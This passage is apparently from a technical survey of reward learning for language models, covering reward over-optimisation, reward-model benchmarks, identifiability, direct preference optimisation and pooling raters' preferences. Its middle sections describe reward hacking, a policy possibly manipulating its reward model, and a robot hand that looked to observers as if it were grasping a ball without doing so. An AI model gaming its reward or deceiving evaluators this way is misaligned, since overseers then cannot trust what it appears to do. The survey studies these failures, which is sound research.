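where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold scores, $K$ the permitted divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p = 1$ and the data are the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about 24%. The measured peaks for their smallest proxy fitted the square root of $\log M$ very well ($R^2 = 0.992$), but $\log M$ itself fitted almost equally well (0.990). The data rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root more clearly than they confirm the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues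 used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, and trained no policies.

One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows both over-optimisation and the weakness of using a gold model as a stand-in for human judgement. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The smallest samples produced nonsense. A small proxy model's top-scoring answer was "A sponge" among ten responses, a description of a tornado among 100, and a pothole among 30,000. The proxy's scores for these answers rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48, the tornado −0.34 and the pothole 0.55, so it scored the pothole above the correct answer. Gao and colleagues list this gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. They also suspect that reward models make correlated mistakes, in which case a proxy would match a gold model more closely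 than it matches people.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy alone cannot explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread. A response with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected gold score of 1.5, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. The expected gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it still rises, so more optimisation still helps.

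For the gold score to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it past the point where extra words help. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to errors of this second type, and take its decline in larger proxies as a sign that those proxies score unfamiliar text more accurately.

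### Penalties, fresh comparisons and ensembles

The standard recipe kept one precaution, the KL penalty, which in Gao and colleagues' tests acted only as a form of early stopping. Runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score at the same divergence, but the penalised policy settled at a smaller divergence. The penalised policy also had a higher proxy score at the same divergence, so the gap between its two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this result. If it holds, a developer still has to know where to stop, which is hard without a gold score. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it doesn't provide the constants for a particular project.

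Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If every stage follows the same curve and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 4$, the formula gives 2.6 for a single stage and 4.0 for four stages. It can't hold as $k$ grows without limit, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The cheetah experiment adds the condition that fresh comparisons must show more than good behaviour, since otherwise the reward may be unfit for training anything else.

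An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy seldom went outside, so the comparisons barely covered the outer room, and single networks sometimes wrongly gave it high scores. Second policies trained on a single network had erratic results, and many scored close to zero. When the scores of five networks were averaged, every second policy did at least as well as the first. The first policies performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual test, which looks only at them, would have missed the improvement.

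Averaging works when the networks make different mistakes. If one of five gives the outer room a false score of 10 and the rest give it 0, the average is 2. But if all five have learned to score longer answers higher, their average will also be higher for longer answers. Several groups have since tried ensembles with language models. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which means exploiting errors in a reward.

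### What held-out accuracy predicts

Without a gold model, developers usually rely on accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Accuracy is easy to measure, but it may not predict the quality of a policy trained on the reward. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out data were equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection, regardless of their size and amount of data. But the held-out labels came from the same gold model that judged the final responses.

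In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models by having real users judge language models trained with them. They used each of nine popular reward models to select preferred and rejected responses to the same 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of selections using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

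Five of the nine reward models improved the policy. The other four left it slightly worse, though within the margin of error. Size predicted the results poorly, and the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. Of the measures tested, accuracy on an earlier collection of human votes best predicted the policy's rating, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no predictive value. On RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues had released in 2024 and which was the most widely used test at the time, higher scores tended to go with worse policies among these nine models.

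With a sample of only nine, a standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues had many measures and subsets of prompts to choose from. They also found that a reward model's results on its weakest categories predicted the policy's rating better than its average result did, which makes sense if training exploits whatever the reward model judges badly.

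In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test using mostly unpublished prompts from real users. Most questions have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. A smaller set has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

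They also compared the new scores with what happened when people put reward models to use, in two larger experiments:

| Study | Reward models | Use | Relation between test and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO, judged by users | Correlation of 0.77 for accuracy on human votes |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 responses, scored on seven standard tests | Correlation of 0.87 |
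| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO, scored on nine standard tests | Detects poor reward models, but hardly separates decent from good |

The high correlation in the second row is unsurprising, because picking the best of 16 responses is much like picking the best of four. *RM-Bench* (2024) likewise found that higher scores on its test went with better best-of-$n$ results in coding and mathematics. Before PPO training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the standard tests. Training with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised that average to about 60, provided that the reward models came from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Without that match, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model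 itself.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite research by Razin and colleagues showing that the variance of a reward model's scores also affects RLHF. A model could order every pair correctly with gaps so small that the policy had almost nothing to learn from. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) cite studies by Wen, Frick, Kim and their co-authors as evidence that accuracy on a fixed set can be a poor predictor. They report the same problem in judges that write out their verdicts.

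RewardBench 2 also tests closed commercial models as judges. An open reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1, higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. In mathematics, however, Gemini scored 89.8 and the open model 77.6. These scores measure how well each model judges a fixed set of responses. None of the PPO runs used a closed model as the reward.

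### An old failure under stronger optimisation

There is a good case that over-optimisation is the classical problem of a misspecified reward. Gao and colleagues describe it as a special case of that problem, and note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell obtained very similar curves in 2020 in toy environments, using proxies that left out some of what mattered. In 2022, Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents trained on a flawed hand-written reward sometimes scored lower on the true reward. In the same year, Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is safe from this failure only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. No realistic number of comparisons could ensure that a reward model meets this condition.

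Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of a gold model. Correcting for response length did not remove the downturn in performance.

The problem is arguably new because both the form and the use of the reward have changed. The robot with the rug could get its three weights wrong, but it couldn't learn to reward something unrelated to them, such as tornadoes. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for policies that match the expert's average features has no equivalent for a network that reads text. Inverse reinforcement learning also uses the current policy's behaviour to correct the reward, while a frozen reward model gets no such correction.

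Gao and colleagues also suggested that a capable policy might actively manipulate its reward model. They did not think their own models could do this, but warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

The older explanation accounts better for the downturn, which also occurs in systems without language or a reward network. But the newer conditions make the downturn harder to prevent and to notice. Developers can update a frozen reward model by paying for more comparisons, but they have no equivalent of the maze's true reward, and more labels from the same people can't reveal a mistake those people consistently make. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from 2017 that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching it approved, so further comparisons from them would have reinforced the error.

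## What comparisons can and cannot determine, 2021 to 2026

Some questions about a reward would remain unanswered however many comparisons people made. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward function. In 2000, Ng and Russell found an extreme case in which a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers have since worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, and when that ambiguity causes harm.

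### Rewards that fit the same evidence

The best-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward, where $\Phi$ is the potential. These are the terms that AIRL had to separate from the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that adding them leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose a robot walks from the hall to the landing and then into the bedroom, where it stops. It earns a reward of 10 for entering the bedroom and 0 for every other step, with no discounting. If the landing is then given a potential of 4 and the other two rooms 0, stepping onto the landing earns 4 and stepping from there into the bedroom earns 10 − 4 = 6, so the whole walk still earns 10. If the robot goes back from the landing to the hall instead, it loses the 4 it gained.

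A person who demonstrates the walk, or who compares complete walks from the hall, would behave the same way under either reward. But if that person compares a short clip of the robot stepping onto the landing with one of it standing in the hall, then under the Bradley–Terry model they would pick the step 50% of the time with the first reward and 98% with the second.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. They treat a source of data as a function $f$. It takes a reward $R$ and returns everything a learner would see with unlimited data, such as an expert's policy or the probability of each answer to each comparison. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the data cannot separate the two rewards, and the learner may end up with either. They treat a use of the reward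 as another function $g$, such as one that returns the optimal policies. The data are sufficient for that use if, for every pair of rewards,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The table gives their main results.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
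| The policy of an expert who errs as Ramachandran and Amir assumed | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Changes to the reward for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to the reward for steps the agent can never reach |
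| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least changes of scale and changes for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |

A game decided by a coin toss illustrates the second row. Rewards of 10 for winning and −10 for losing average zero, and so do rewards of 0 for both. An expert deciding whether to play would behave the same way under either pair. Someone comparing a clip of a win with a clip of a loss would prefer the win under the first pair and have no preference under the second, so comparisons can distinguish reward pairs that demonstrations cannot.

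The difference matters if the game changes. With a coin that wins 90% of the time, playing is worth 8 on average under the first pair of rewards and still 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment may take almost any value wherever the new environment behaves differently. If the environment stays the same and the aim is an optimal policy, the ambiguities in the table are harmless, except those left by error-free comparisons.

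Error-free comparisons reveal less about rewards than noisy ones. If people always pick the clip with the higher reward, their answers give only the order of the clips, so a reward gap of 0.1 produces the same answers as a gap of 3. If they err as often as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a gap of 0.1 splits their answers about 52 to 48, and a gap of 3 splits them 95 to 5. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information about the size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed pattern of errors.

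The third row also assumes more than most experiments provide. It allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, even between a single step and an empty clip, and it treats the person's reliability $\beta$ as known. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of equal length, which cannot determine a constant added to the reward at each step. Every row assumes unlimited data, so the table shows the most a method could learn. Over-optimisation can happen when a method has learned much less than that, in text that nobody has judged.

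### A free constant for every prompt

When only answers to the same prompt are compared, a different constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing the predictions for those comparisons, as with search queries in RankNet. For example, if a reward model gives two answers to a question about Paris scores of 2 and 1, it predicts that 73% of people prefer the first, since $\sigma(2 - 1) = 0.73$. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to that question changes the scores to 12 and 11, but the prediction is still $\sigma(12 - 11) = 0.73$, so no comparison of answers to this question can reveal the change.

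This is potential shaping, with a potential of −10 at the prompt (the starting state) and 0 at every later state. The table's fourth row requires all starting states to have the same potential, because it includes comparisons between trajectories with different starts.

Suppose also that the best answer to a question about Rome scores 3. It outscores both Paris answers before the change and scores below both afterwards, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer who keeps only answers that score above 5 would keep both Paris answers or neither, depending on a constant that the comparisons don't determine. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) names the lack of a trustworthy threshold as a key limitation of Bradley–Terry reward models. In practice, one network scores the answers to every prompt, so training settles on some constant for each prompt. The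 comparisons across prompts that Sun and colleagues tried would provide evidence about these constants.

### From the penalised objective to direct preference optimisation

The constant makes no difference to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at least at the optimum. For one prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

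where $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. To prove the earlier formula for the best policy, write it out in full:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\lambda\big)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

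and substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\lambda \log Z(x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

For the Paris question, let $\lambda = 1$ and suppose the two answers are the only possible ones and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/2. With scores of 2 and 1, $Z$ is 5.05 and the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. Raising the scores to 12 and 11 multiplies $Z$ by about 22,000 but doesn't change the policy.

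Rafailov and colleagues used this result in 2023 to remove the separate reward model. As Zeng and colleagues explain in their tutorial, direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the equation for $r(x,y)$ above. Its last term, $\lambda \log Z(x)$, would be impossible to compute for real text, because $Z$ adds up every possible response. But it has the same value for every answer to a prompt, so it is a constant of exactly the kind that comparisons cannot detect. It cancels from the difference between two rewards:

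$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

DPO puts this difference into the usual loss for comparisons, with the language model being trained, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

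Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward, a score computed from the ratio of two language models' probabilities. In the Paris example, the best policy has implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62. Both are lower than the original scores of 2 and 1 by $\log Z$, which is 1.62. Researchers later used such probability ratios to study base models.

DPO trains only on stored comparisons, without keeping a reward network in memory or generating new responses, so it is much simpler to run than PPO. The two methods would give the same result if every step of the derivation held exactly, but DPO fits $\pi$ directly to the comparisons, without requiring it to be the best policy for a separately learned reward.

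Zeng and colleagues give an example in which DPO and RLHF differ. The reference model writes each of two responses half the time and never writes a third. The only comparison in the data favours the first response over the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the second response has zero probability and the first has any probability above zero. A model that writes the third response 90% of the time can therefore reach this minimum, although nobody has judged that response. RLHF excludes this model because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never writes.

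The tutorial also reports a test on Bai and colleagues' conversation data in which GPT-4 rated the PPO model's answer better in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%. The rest were ties. Sun and van der Schaar likewise conclude that PPO can do better with careful tuning, while DPO is more stable and needs less tuning.

If the reference model assigns every response the same probability and $\lambda = 1$, the formula for $\pi^*$ becomes the maximum entropy distribution that Ziebart and colleagues applied to Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with a response in place of a route. They observed the drivers' routes and inferred the reward, whereas PPO uses a known reward to train a policy. DPO also trains a policy, but does so by fitting the reward implied by that policy to people's comparisons.

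### Whether RLHF is inverse reinforcement learning

Sun and van der Schaar count both RLHF and DPO as inverse reinforcement learning because both infer an objective from human feedback. Zeng and colleagues give a more specific argument. A demonstration is a choice of one response from all possible ones, and a comparison is a choice from two. Take a person who writes responses with the probabilities in $\pi^*$, and restrict the options to $y_w$ and $y_l$. If the odds between the two stay the same, as Luce's axiom requires, the person chooses $y_w$ with probability

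$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w \mid x) + \pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\lambda} + \log\frac{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

If $\pi_0$ is uniform, the last term vanishes, and setting $\lambda = 1$ then gives the Bradley–Terry model. On this view, RLHF is the special case of inverse reinforcement learning with two options.

The condition on $\pi_0$ matters. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reference model writes the first nine times as often as the second. Under the formula, a labeller will prefer the first 90% of the time, even though a labeller has no reason to favour whatever a language model tends to write. The formula describes somebody producing answers, and it fits somebody judging them only when the reference model drops out of it.

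Identifiability gives the argument some further support. If people did write in proportion to $\pi^*$, unlimited demonstrations would reveal $\pi^*$, and the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_0$ would determine the reward up to one constant for each prompt, just as unlimited comparisons would. But people probably don't write this way. Someone who needs a haiku writes the first decent one that comes to mind, so the absence of other haiku from the data is weak evidence about their quality.

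The two approaches also share methods. Zeng and colleagues describe one that learns only from demonstrations. It fits a reward that scores each demonstration above the language model's own answer to the same prompt, trains the policy on that reward, and repeats both steps. It uses the same kind of data as inverse reinforcement learning, and its loss can be the usual one for comparisons. But if the reward can be any function, inverse reinforcement learning adds little to plain imitation. Every policy that generates only responses the reference model could generate is optimal for some reward, $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, so requiring a policy to be optimal for some reward excludes almost nothing. Ho and Ermon found much the same for robots in 2016.

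Skalse and colleagues, however, describe inverse reinforcement learning more narrowly, as inferring a reward from an expert's demonstrations by inverting a model of how the expert plans. A taxi driver has to work out where each turn will lead, but a labeller just picks between two finished answers, so there is no planning to invert, and fitting the reward model is a form of logistic regression. By this definition, RLHF estimates preferences and then does ordinary reinforcement learning. Sun and van der Schaar's own table of methods lists RLHF and DPO under preference-based reinforcement learning, in a different row from inverse reinforcement learning.

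The narrower definition is more useful for comparing old methods with new ones because it makes clear what work RLHF avoids. Its weak point is the claim that labellers never think about planning, since they may well do so when judging behaviour that is still under way.

### Judging the decision or the outcome

The standard model of preferences between clips assumes that people compare the sum of rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the car is still undamaged, but most people would probably prefer the second.

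Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip $\tau$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. The person prefers clip A to clip B with probability $\sigma(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))$.

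Suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and loses 1 for each step it takes. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people choose each equally often. Clip A ends three steps from the goal and clip B ends seven steps from it, so the regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and that of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer A 98% of the time.

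Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also prove that this is not guaranteed if people judge by summed reward. One reason is that adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change comparisons of equally long clips. If the reward in the example changes from −1 to +1 per step, those comparisons stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Under the regret model, the same change would alter which clips contain good decisions, so people's answers would change too.

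Comparisons of outcomes can also fail to determine whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win or lose, a loss is worth −10, and the safe option is worth 0. People who judge outcomes without error prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, whether a win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth 11. In that case, people who judge decisions would prefer the gamble to the safe option even if it lost.

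Knox and colleagues studied how people judge behavior by asking subjects recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery agent moving around a grid. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the episode. Each step earned −1 on a white road and −2 on brick, and cells could also hold coins worth 1 or roadblocks worth −1. The regret model predicted the subjects' choices better than the summed-reward model, and rewards learned with it also tended to produce better policies.

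This is one simple world in which a person can see the best route. The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true where people lack expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded. The regret model also takes more computation, because computing $V^*$ for a candidate reward means finding the best policy for that reward. Knox and colleagues had to approximate $V^*$. With the regret model, learning from comparisons would need the planning that had made inverse reinforcement learning slow, and RLHF would come closer to meeting the narrow definition.

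The summed-reward and regret models make identical predictions about comparisons of single chatbot answers. Two finished answers to one prompt have the same $V^*(s_0)$, and nothing follows them, so $V^*(s_k)$ is zero and the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. This equivalence need not hold in a conversation, where more turns can follow a reply. Knox and colleagues add that language-model developers usually treat a whole response as a single step. Under the summed-reward model, comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor, so they cannot determine how much later turns should count. They do contain this information under the regret model, because the regret of even a single step depends on the discount factor.

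*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what happens when people judge by regret but the learning method assumes summed reward. The method then learns the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. With certain outcomes and no discounting, this is

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a,s') + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

This is the true reward after potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. Mistaking it for the reward therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged, apart from any error in the free constant. Problems arise when the environment changes, as they did with AIRL's unrestricted reward, because $V^*$ still reflects the old environment.

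No model of human choice will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, while experiments contradict both assumptions. They cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Learning the model of the person along with the reward does not easily solve the problem, because the same losing moves in chess could come from someone who wants to win and plays badly or someone who wants to lose and plays well. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong reward is tolerable when a method only has to imitate behaviour, but not when it is meant to discover what people want.

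### Many raters and one score

The discussion so far has assumed one person with one reward to find, but developers usually pool comparisons from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and the instructions the rater followed or the day of the week could be others.

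Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by their average win rate if people compare every pair equally often and the reward can be any function. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. When the loss is minimized, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If response B has a higher score than response A, the model predicts that B does better than A against any given opponent, so B's predicted average, and therefore its actual average, is higher.

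Suppose 51% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% | | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | | 24.5% | −0.80 |

The ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the data. In one example, a majority prefers response A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted model predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do. Without the comparisons involving C, A would have scored 0.04 higher than B.

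*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failing of the Borda count, which may pass over an option that would beat every other in a direct vote. Many people could still reasonably call B the fairer result here, because every rater ranks it first or second, while 49% rank A last.

The rankings alone cannot determine whether A or B is better, because they omit how strong people's preferences are. Suppose the first group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the second group values them at 0, 2 and 1. The average values are then 5.1, 1.49 and 0.49. In every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average, but Bradley–Terry training still ranks B first. With the same rankings but different values, B could have the highest average.

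Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 20. Including it is worth 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the gain were 2 instead of 20, the average would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, because the same comparisons can fit different orders.

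The learned order of responses matches the order of their average values if the hidden context affects every response independently and with the same spread, and the noise is not too unusual. Random mistakes by raters may meet these conditions. Differences in raters' income or politics don't, because they affect some responses much more than others.

Raters may also gain by lying. In the 51–49 example, suppose the larger group claims to rank the responses A, C, B, when its true ranking is A, B, C. The average win rates become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so the group's favourite, A, now has the highest score.

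The comparison with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of related outputs and changes as developers collect data. The Borda theorem is also limited because it assumes that people have compared every pair of responses. In real data each response typically appears in one comparison, and the network has to generalise to the pairs that nobody compared.

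### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss when people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's equation from 1927 with the correlation set to zero and the unequal spreads kept. A second version gives a probability to each of a fixed set of scores. In the 51–49 example, this version could give A a score of 3 with probability 0.51 and 0 with probability 0.49, while B always scores 2 and C always scores 1. These distributions reproduce all three win rates exactly, and they show that A is the response people disagree about.

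Siththaranjan and colleagues tried both versions on Bai and colleagues' data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but hid which was which. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the version with a mean and a spread, the share was 89% for helpfulness data, 77% for harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture.

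They also collected answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired each harmful answer with a safe one. The table shows how often reward models scored the harmful answer higher and how often they agreed with people about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. The last two rows use the version with a fixed set of scores.

| Training data and score | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
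|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, 1% point of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its learned distribution, not from learning the distribution alone. This pessimistic score is low for any answer some raters would strongly dislike. The test used fixed pairs of answers and did not train policies on these rewards. One drawback is that choosing answers by this score would also leave out information that annoys most users but greatly helps a few, such as information about the Pell Grant.

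*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* takes up the idea in 2026 with a language model that gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that people prefer one response to another is the probability that its rating is higher when both ratings are drawn at random. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every response has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. A distribution with two peaks can represent raters who disagree. An optional extra stage uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality, which addresses the missing threshold. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. Those benchmarks measure how often a model picks the right response, so the result doesn't show that the two-peaked distributions match real disagreements.

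Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use scores. Zeng and colleagues describe three raters who rank three responses 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer response 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rankings gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Nash learning instead fits a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. It then looks for a policy whose responses no other policy can beat more than half the time, setting aside the effect of a KL penalty. In one summarisation experiment, a model trained this way won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF, though this test suits Nash learning, which optimises for winning comparisons.

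Without the penalty, the answer for the cycle is to give each response a third of the time, and the answer in the 51–49 example is to give A every time. Always giving A leaves 49% of raters with their last choice, whereas the pessimistic score would select B.

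## What pretraining contributes to a reward model, 2024 to 2026

Comparisons do not fully determine a reward, and limited data do not settle the scores of most unjudged responses. In a reward model for a language model, many of those scores depend on the base model, which is the pretrained or instruction-tuned language model that training starts from. Classical reward learning had no equivalent starting point.

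### A weighted sum of learned features

Suppose a developer freezes the base model and trains only the last layer. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the list of numbers that the base model computes from prompt $x$ and response $y$. This has the same form as Springall's regression and the reward of the robot with the rug, but the features in $h$ came from learning to predict text.

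Without these features, a reward model would have to learn concepts from comparisons alone. A comparison can show that people prefer one refund policy to another, but no realistic number of comparisons would teach a network what a refund is. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives this as the reason developers usually build reward models by fine-tuning language models, which already have the necessary understanding of meaning.

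With $h$ fixed, fitting $w$ is logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features, so classical statistical tools work again. Sun and van der Schaar describe one example, a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues that finds the main directions in which the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses vary, and treats each direction as a separate set of weights. The first direction matched the majority's preferences, and others corresponded to particular attributes of a response. The method thus recovers something like a readable list of features, though only after training.

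### Choosing comparisons by Fisher information

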